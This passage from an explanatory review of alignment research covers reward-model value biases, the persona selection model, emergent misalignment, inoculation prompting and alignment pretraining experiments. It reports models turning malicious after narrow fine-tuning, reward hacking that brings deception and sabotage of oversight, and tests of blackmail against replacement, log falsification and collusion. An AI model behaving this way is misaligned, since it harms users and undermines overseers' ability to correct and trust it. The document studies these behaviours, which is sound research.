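Identical labels can leave such a difference in place. Suppose training on the same ordinary comparisons gives the output layer of both reward models a weight of 2 on a feature that measures roughly how good something sounds. If Gemma represents "love" with 1.5 on this feature and "freedom" with 1.0, its reward model scores "love" higher by 1.0, which means a predicted 73% chance that people prefer it. If Llama has these two values reversed, the same weight puts "freedom" ahead by the same margin. No labeller has compared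 the two words, and extra comparisons of recipes or computer programs would do little to correct either model. The gap could grow if training kept raising the weight on this feature relative to others, as may have happened with Qwen. This is only one possible mechanism, and Christian and colleagues leave open how the values are passed on.

### How much of this comes from pretraining

According to the study's title, the biases come from pretraining, but every reward model in the study started from an instruction-tuned model, and post-training can also set values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express, and that later preference training rarely changes them. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of base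 model had a more lasting effect than the feedback data or training method, but they also started from instruction-tuned models.

The word probabilities of the pretrained models are therefore the only direct evidence about pretraining. They are good evidence that the bias began there, since they lean the same way before any post-training. We still don't know how much of the reward models' bias comes from pretraining. Training reward models from the pretrained versions on the same pairs would help to settle this. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from base versions of Llama and Qwen, but they measured skill rather than values.

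One-word answers probably also exaggerate the effect. Reward models learn from full responses, so single words are unfamiliar to them and the labels have had little influence on how they score them. Another sign of this is that most of the ten reward models in the 2025 study gave higher scores to more common English words, although a word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer. The researchers suspected leakage from the base models. When they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, they found patterns similar to those for single tokens. But neither study trained an assistant with these reward models to see whether the effect would carry over to its advice, for instance on whether to take a job abroad or stay near family.

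Three families are also too few to identify a cause. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in their training text, vocabularies and design, and any of these could matter. A gap between two reward models also does not show which is closer to what people value, or whether either is close.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) directly compared the political opinions of seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using the same American survey data as Santurkar and colleagues' study of language models. For this comparison, each model scored every available answer to a question, and the study converted the scores into a distribution in which each answer's share is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

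Overall agreement between reward models and people depended mostly on the model, and in a second dataset it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the groups that the models matched better were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 across income groups and 0.83 across political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and they also matched people on low incomes relatively well.

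The overall figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Four answers with rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 get shares of 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the shares would be 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Both reward models rank the answers identically, and the second would train the same assistant if β were also ten times larger. Yet the first model's shares look much more like those of a divided public. Nearly even shares may also partly explain the shared ranking of groups, as they may have for base models.

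Even so, the pattern resembles the one Santurkar and colleagues found in base models rather than the one in tuned assistants. Either inheritance from pretraining or overlap in the preference data could explain this, and Elle doesn't separate the two.

Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly helped, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. Developers who want a reward model to represent a neglected group probably can't do it with a prompt.

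In tests of social stereotypes, the seven models had less in common. Some usually gave the highest score to the stereotyped answer, while others preferred the answer that the question couldn't be settled. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a left-leaning bias in reward models, including ones the researchers trained only on datasets about truthfulness. The bias was larger in larger models. The researchers could not tell whether the bias came from the datasets or from what the language models had already learned about truth and politics.

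### Biases that come from the labels

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) ran the opposite test in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, keeping the starting model fixed and changing the data. For each of two conversation datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different random subsets, all starting from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. They could then compare how well models ranked a pair they had trained on with how well other models ranked it without having seen it.

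In one dataset, the responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned which language models people usually liked. They did badly on unseen pairs in which someone had preferred a response from an unpopular model. The reward models could not learn this pattern from the other dataset, because the competing responses always came from the same model. There they did much worse on unseen pairs from one group of less educated users, nearly all of whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a separate round. In both datasets, the reward models ranked pairs more accurately when the preferred response complied with the request. The first two effects depended on how the datasets were assembled, so a different base model would probably not have removed them.

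Some biases may come from both the base model and the preference data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how much more probable each one was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and compared this with the reward. The correlations had an average magnitude of only about 0.1, but every reward model had some with magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.4. Style might affect the reward because the reward model started from a related language model, or because such models wrote much of its preference data.

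Fein and colleagues reduced simpler biases, such as those for or against long answers, by removing one direction from the reward model's hidden state. They class sensitivity to style as resistant to this correction because it is entangled with the content of a response. They warn that an assistant may receive inflated rewards just for writing in the style of its own base model if the reward model also favours that style.

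### Why the KL penalty can't remove a shared bias

The KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model only if the reference model doesn't share the flaw. From the solution of the penalised objective, the odds between two responses A and B satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A|x)}{\pi^*(B|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)}+\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose people are evenly divided between "love" and "freedom", but the reference model chooses "love" 80% of the time and a reward model from the same family scores "love" 1.0 higher than "freedom". The table shows how often the trained assistant would choose "love" if one or both models had this bias.

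| β | Bias only in the reference | Bias only in the reward | Bias in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 56% | 84% |
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 98% | 99.5% |

If only the reward model is biased, increasing the penalty weight β moves the assistant back towards an even split between the two options. If the reference model has the same bias, the assistant chooses the favoured option at least 80% of the time at any β, because a strong penalty returns it to the reference model's bias and a weak one lets the reward model add to that bias.

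*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case in the second column, where the reward represents people perfectly but the reference model still passes on its bias. It proposes replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which removes the reference model from the solution. At β = 1, the assistant then reproduces the reward model's preferences. In the example, this would lower the share of "love" from 92% to 73%. The remaining bias is the reward model's own, so regularisation, as Christian and colleagues put it, "addresses only half the problem".

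A reward model from another family might have the opposite bias. If it scored "freedom" 1.0 higher than "love", the assistant would choose "love" 60% of the time at β = 1. But the two biases would offset each other only by chance, and combining models from different families is awkward in practice. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as their assistant, because mixing vocabularies is complicated to implement. Even then, the assistant improved less when it and the reward model had different starting models.

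A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons between responses that express the different suspected values. If labellers split evenly between "love" and "freedom", the training loss pushes the two rewards toward equality. That would correct the reward model, but the assistant would still choose "love" 80% of the time, as in the second column. This remedy also requires developers to know which values to compare, and researchers identified agency and communion only by ranking the whole vocabulary.

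## Personas learned in pretraining and what fine-tuning selects

A base model learned to predict authors who disagree with one another, so it has no single set of values. It can simulate different characters, which researchers call personas, and post-training makes one of them, a helpful AI assistant, the default. On this view, fine-tuning changes a model's values mainly by changing which character it portrays. This would explain some strange results. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to recommend crimes. It is less clear whether the network has any goals apart from those of its characters.

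### One predictor, many authors

To predict the rest of a text well, a model has to estimate who is writing it. If c stands for a possible author or character, the prediction works roughly like a weighted average:

$$P(y|x)=\sum_c P(c|x)\,P(y|x,c)$$

Suppose a questionnaire asks whether eating meat is wrong, and the model assigns a 70% probability to the respondent being a meat-eater and 30% to their being a vegetarian. If 5% of meat-eaters and 90% of vegetarians say yes, the model gives "yes" a probability of 30.5%, even though few people in this population are undecided. Once the text contains a "yes", the probability that the respondent is a vegetarian rises to 89%, and the model's predictions for later questions shift towards the answers a vegetarian would give.

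"The model's values" can therefore refer to any of the following:

- the average over all the writers who might have produced a text
- the values of a particular persona that a prompt calls for
- the values of the assistant persona, which post-training makes the default
- goals of the network itself, separate from any persona, if it has any

Surveys of base models measure an average over the model's personas, and so do the word probabilities that favour "freedom" in Llama and "love" in Gemma. Users of a finished product mostly interact with the assistant persona.

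### From simulators to persona selection

Several writers developed this idea before anyone tested it thoroughly. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting a document involves inferring its author's beliefs and goals. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a model from the characters it simulates in *Simulators*. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described chatbots as role-playing. In a 2025 essay, nostalgebraist added that the assistant was an underwritten character when developers first asked models to play it, so the models had to fill in the rest.

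Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave the idea its present name and claimed no originality for it. Their theory has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the assistant is like.
2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example raises the weight of personas that would have responded that way and lowers the weight of the others.
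3. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation and other context continue to affect which version of the assistant appears.
4. The assistant persona's traits are a key determinant of how the finished system behaves.

Under the theory, post-training can teach new abilities, such as a developer's own syntax for calling tools. The theory doesn't require the assistant to be one coherent character, or the model to portray it well. Models can also stop portraying the character. For example, when a user asks a chatbot to repeat one word many times, the output can eventually start to resemble pretraining text. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour the assistant persona explains.

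### A training example as evidence

The update in the second part of the theory is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

$$P(c|x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y|x,c)$$

It has the same form as the solution to the KL-penalised objective, with characters in place of responses. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on answers to ordinary programming requests, and each answer contains a security flaw the user didn't ask for. The figures below are invented.

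| Character | Before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 1% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Well-meaning but careless | 9% | 10% | 39% | 7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 93% |

After three examples, malice best explains the code. A malicious character also gives dangerous medical advice and threatens people, so the model becomes more likely to do both, even though neither appears in the training examples.

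If the user had asked for insecure code, the same answers would be weak evidence of character. Suppose the competent and careless programmers would each comply 80% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. Three examples would then raise the probability of malice from 1% to only 1.4%.

The theory also applies to preference pairs. Marks and colleagues compare two ways for an assistant to keep its developer's instructions confidential. It can deny having any instructions, or say that it can't disclose them. Both protect the instructions, but the denial is a lie, so rewarding it should favour a character who is more willing to lie in general. A labeller who judges only confidentiality would miss this difference.

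The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody has measured in the pretraining text. If careless programmers added such flaws 50% of the time, three examples would leave the probability of malice at only 10% and carelessness at 90%. The theory could therefore have fit either outcome, so explaining a known result supports it less than predicting a new one would.

Fine-tuning also cannot be exact Bayesian updating. A fourth character might put a flaw in every program but be otherwise kind, with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. Three examples of flawed code would raise that probability to 7%, and ten would raise it to 91%, because the malicious character in the table adds a flaw only half the time. Under exact updating, the harm should therefore stay confined to code after thousands of examples. In practice the harm spreads, perhaps because gradient training moves more easily towards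 familiar characters than towards an odd one that fits the data better.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered this spread in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on the corresponding good advice didn't become misaligned.

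Training on subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. This fits the idea that training answers are evidence about the character of whoever gives them, since absurd advice could come from someone joking. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical answers. Training on mixtures of good and bad answers caused misalignment too, once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

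Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

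In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment after reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. This is more worrying because developers can reward cheating without noticing it. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Perhaps cheating suggests a dishonest character more than a cruel one, though the two teams also used different models and measures.

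*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning weakens the effects of a model's earlier safety training. If this were the only cause, a model without such training should become much less misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. But that version had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on bad advice could have weakened the effects of that training too.

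Other cases are hard to explain as the loss of safety training. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century, for example saying that the United States had 38 states. The training seems to have changed the period in which the model's character lives.

### The same data with a different prompt

If a training example does harm because of what it implies about the assistant, adding a prompt that explains the behaviour should reduce the harm, a technique developers call inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short instruction to every training example, fine-tuned the model as usual, and tested it without the instruction.

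In one demonstration, GPT-4.1 was trained on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

They then trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The instruction greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It's surprising that such data causes misalignment at all, and the persona theory explains it only if the model associates unpopular tastes with bad character.

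The content of the instruction matters. Describing the assistant as one whose code often has subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded description that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The equivalent prompt for Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

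Tan and colleagues explain their results by how surprising the training examples are. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, each example adds little to the loss, so there is less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. In a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues similarly found that prompts which elicited the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards. The surprise explanation is compatible with characters but doesn't require them. The Bayesian example works the same way, because a request for insecure code makes such code unsurprising from anyone.

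Tan and colleagues tested the method only in supervised fine-tuning, but it also seems to work in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment after reward hacking in production training.

Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues still brought out broad misalignment with other prompts, including one about code security with no mention of malice. A fixed training prompt can also make good behaviour depend on the prompt, according to Riché and Warncke, cited in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). The developer may end up with a model that behaves well by default but has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

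### Features that fine-tuning reuses

Researchers can also look for the characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice.

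From 2.1 million features, the researchers singled out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed such answers. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's answers showed no misalignment at that level. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

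*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Such features appear early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from early checkpoints, could still steer the model after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models represented emotion as clearly as instruction-tuned ones. Marks and colleagues also cite an "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with being an AI assistant, which in base models seems to represent helpful human characters.

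This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses existing features, but the methods are biased towards that conclusion. An autoencoder trained on pretraining data will mostly find features that matter in pretraining data, and features that post-training creates may be harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They also cite studies that found new features after post-training, often related to refusals or chat format, though in one study the new features made up less than 1% of the total.

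Fine-tuning can also reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues reduced a model's misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. This is consistent with training having switched the model between characters it had learned in pretraining, although any shallow change might be as easy to undo.

### A prediction about base models

The persona theory implies that a base model should recognise the characters a post-trained model plays. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this with Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The post-trained version answered questions about everyday temptations, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. In some runs, it had a hidden instruction to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious.

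The base model then scored each remaining answer x to a question q under two descriptions of the assistant, A and B:

$$\Lambda(x)=\log P(x\mid A,q)-\log P(x\mid B,q)$$

A was an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and B was an ordinary one. When Amram added up the scores of 30 answers, a set from A scored higher than a set from B 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram asked the post-trained model which assistant had written each answer, it was right 36% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time. A Qwen base model reached 82% on Olmo's answers, so the clues aren't specific to one model family.

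The test has limits, because a vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention and no opportunity to act on it, separated the harmful assistant from the ordinary one just as well. The vaguer description also picked out an assistant instructed only to love owls, so it probably detected little more than the presence of an instruction. But the base model could distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship 88% of the time, which a general effect of instructions can't explain. Amram's result supports the claim that prompted characters draw on patterns from pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about the default assistant, whose character comes from training rather than from a prompt.

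### Behaviour that no character would show

Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence that seem to count against their theory. Assistants make mistakes that people with comparable knowledge wouldn't, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They also contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, then told the user it was incorrect, and then said it was correct after all. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, although no sensible character would find such strings persuasive.

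They reply that the model may be portraying the assistant badly. An author who can't do arithmetic will write a mathematician who makes mistakes, and an actor given contradictory directions may give an incoherent performance. They compare using the gibberish strings to getting the author drunk.

This reply is plausible for arithmetic, where there is independent evidence that models have trouble with digits. But if it is applied freely, almost no observation could count against the theory, because any act that doesn't fit a character could be called a failed portrayal. The theory is most useful where it predicts a specific change in behaviour, as it does for inoculation.

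### Goals outside the persona

The most important dispute for safety is whether the assistant persona is the only source of goals in the system. If it is, aligning the system mostly means giving that persona good values. If it isn't, another source of goals could control a persona that has good values. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question, and the table adds observations that would favour each one.

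| View | Where goals come from | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | Goals that change whenever the character changes |
| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Switches of character that serve something training rewarded but no character wants |
| Actor | Another persona, who is playing the assistant | Lapses that reveal a second, recognisably human-like character |
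| Masked shoggoth | The network itself, pictured as an alien creature behind a friendly mask | One goal that persists across very different characters and outside conversations |

Marks and colleagues also consider a narrative view, in which the model simulates a whole story. A sincere assistant could then turn bad because that seems to fit the plot.

A well-meaning character may not be enough to keep a model from misleading users if a router, a mechanism outside the characters, chooses which one the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob isn't lying when he says he doesn't know, but the user is still misled about what the model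 knows. A lie detector trained on dishonest characters might miss this, and if it did, that would be evidence for a router.

Evidence from prompts outside the chat format is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting and continued it as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. This counts against the idea that the network is always pursuing a goal of its own.

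A coin-flip experiment suggests the opposite. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a dice problem if a coin lands heads, and be asked for a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

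A model that only predicted what users would say should not have this bias, so post-training must have changed more than what the assistant says. This doesn't establish that the network has goals, because the assistant's preferences could have spread to other characters, or the model could have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would like.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B that predicts which tasks the default assistant prefers, then tested whether it also predicts other personas' preferences. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the direction still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. When personas chose between two tasks, pushing the activations for one task up along this direction and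 those for the other down could make all six personas choose either task almost every time.

The direction thus seems to represent, at least partly, what the current persona prefers. If a single agent were playing all the personas, its own preferences might appear as a shared bias across them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but they searched only for simple linear patterns, mostly in personas created by prompts. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering had no comparable effect, and a direction fitted to the assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Personas may be more separate in larger models.

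More reinforcement learning could also make a model's behaviour depend less on personas. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess at a superhuman level without simulating anybody, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues argue that simulating a person is an easier way for language models to pursue goals, because they already know how to do it and post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a person could plausibly show. They expect this argument to weaken if developers train models on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. Their impression, which they haven't tested by measurement, is that the persona theory didn't become noticeably less useful as post-training grew considerably during 2025.

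## Whether pretrained dispositions survive later training

Later training can weaken a disposition that a model learned in pretraining, hide it or leave it unchanged. Which of these happens seems to depend a great deal on whether the later training covers the situations where the disposition matters. The two most direct experiments added documents about AI behaviour early in training. The documents' effect lasted through post-training in a small model, but in a larger one it didn't extend to realistic agent tasks.

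### What counts as persistence

A disposition persists if two models that differ because of their pretraining still differ after identical later training. Resistance and rebound are easy to mistake for persistence. Resistance means a model is harder to train away from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it. Rebound means old behaviour returns after a little further fine-tuning.

A disposition can persist without resistance if later training puts no pressure on it. It can also disappear and then rebound. For example, a model may stop insulting users after post-training but start again once a customer fine-tunes it on something else.

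Under the KL-penalised objective, the best attainable model's log-odds between two answers differ from the starting model's by the difference in reward divided by β. This shift does not depend on the starting model, so training two models with the same reward and β preserves the difference between their log-odds, however strong the training is. For example, if one base model chooses the misaligned answer 45% of the time and another 9%, training that cuts the odds of that answer tenfold brings them to 7.6% and 1.0%. A short test could easily miss the remaining gap of less than 7 percentage points, down from 36, although the first model's odds are still about eight times the second's.

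A model at the optimum of supervised fine-tuning reproduces the answers in its training examples wherever it started, so differences from pretraining disappear in situations the examples cover. In other situations, the examples don't determine what the model does, and pretraining can still affect its behaviour.

### Documents about AI in pretraining

Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive their makers or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on such text makes a model behave the same way. They measured the alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when prompted to act as an AI assistant.

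They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that caught 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's. The documents were written in forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots.

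The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and other online material, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

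| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first model's 45% is weak evidence of any disposition. The documents about misaligned AI only brought the model to the level of guessing. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect. The 6% on textbook questions is the best evidence for this, because the model had seen no documents written for those scenarios.

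All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, a small share of which were about safety. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained on aligned documents 9%. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. In log-odds, about 78% of the difference remained, but this figure is rough because a system prompt can itself change the answers.

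Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Pretraining still influenced the outcome, but the misaligned disposition did not persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Post-training also made the model trained on aligned documents slightly more misaligned in several settings. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, and the test, which concerned deception and power-seeking.

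The difference also persisted after further fine-tuning on harmless tasks, but the aligned documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. Each model was trained only once, the post-training included no reinforcement learning, and choosing between two described actions is much simpler than acting as an agent.

### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy received neither set of documents.

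All three then went through reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

On Tice's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. However, all three chose the aligned option much more often than Tice's models had, so some of the narrowing could be because percentages near the top of the scale have less room to differ.

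The researchers also ran seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to provoke deception, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail a person who threatened to replace it. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained on neither.

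The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on programming tasks that a model could not pass honestly. The three models did not differ significantly on average. The model with aligned documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved verifying a long document.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

The experiments found effects in the same direction on the one test they share. Tice and colleagues did not test their models on agentic tasks because the models were too weak for them. How far the effect extends is therefore unresolved, and several differences between the experiments could be relevant.

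| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | After pretraining |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | 340 million tokens, unmixed |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, chat and agent tasks |

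The stage and amount probably don't explain everything. In another version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of aligned documents, in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. A larger model trained on far more text might still need more documents, and neither team measured how the required amount grows with scale.

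The model may also have learned something too narrow to carry over to agent tasks. The AI's dilemma is the subject of the story in the documents, whereas in an agent task the model has to identify the opportunity to misbehave among files and tool outputs. If the documents never affected its behaviour in such tasks, reinforcement learning had no disposition to remove there.

Reinforcement learning could also have overwhelmed a disposition that did exist. OpenAI found that scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, and that this training mattered more than the documents did, except on Tice's questions. Comparing the models on agent tasks before reasoning training would help separate the two explanations, but a model with so little practice at following instructions would do most of those tasks badly.

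A third possibility, which OpenAI's researchers offer as a hypothesis, would explain why both kinds of document sometimes helped. Training on documents about misaligned AI may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever option the AI in the story takes, and the model might then learn good behaviour more quickly from later training. The researchers also warn that such documents might teach a model to recognise when it is being tested, which would improve its scores without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

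### Following values through post-training

Some studies add documents to the pretraining data to test whether a deliberate change to the model survives later training. Others track the values a model expresses during post-training and find that fine-tuning can change its opinions very quickly.

*Value Drifts* fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a public dataset of synthetic instructions. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or took no side. On these topics, 72% of the answers in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

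The models' stances depended on the fine-tuning data. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak after 9% of the training. When it trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by one point and the supportive share by 15. The Qwen models moved in the same directions. Since the dataset could change a base model's stance, and different base models could end up with similar stances, pretraining evidently has only a weak effect on opinions that the fine-tuning examples cover.

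In the paper's figures, the effect of standard preference training varies by topic, although the paper concludes that this stage rarely changes values. On climate change, preference training raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points with one algorithm and 27 with another, which is more than training on Alpaca had changed the answers on immigration. On abortion, the share of supportive answers rose by only 5 to 11 points.

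How much preference training changes a model's stances may depend mostly on how the chosen and rejected responses differ. In the two standard datasets, they usually expressed similar values and differed in style. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured and moved the model part of the way towards a stance it didn't favour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty still changed the model's stances little, although a smaller β allowed more change.

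Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, shows larger changes from preference training. Its developers released a checkpoint after every stage, so researchers can compare its ranking of 265 values between stages. The ranking changed most during ordinary instruction tuning and DPO, less during fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The base model tended to comply with harmful requests, instruction tuning made it more cautious, and DPO reversed some of that caution.

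Much of this movement may reflect a single disposition, the tendency to refuse. For many of the values, refusing was the answer that best expressed the value, so a model that refuses more often moves up on all of them. The small effect of reinforcement learning is also weak evidence that reasoning training alone did not erase a disposition in OpenAI's experiment, although the two training runs may have differed greatly in scale.

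Traits that fine-tuning data seldom address may last longer. Murthy and colleagues studied how models balance honesty and kindness, with questions such as what to tell a friend whose cake deserves two stars out of five. They fitted the answers to a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker maximises

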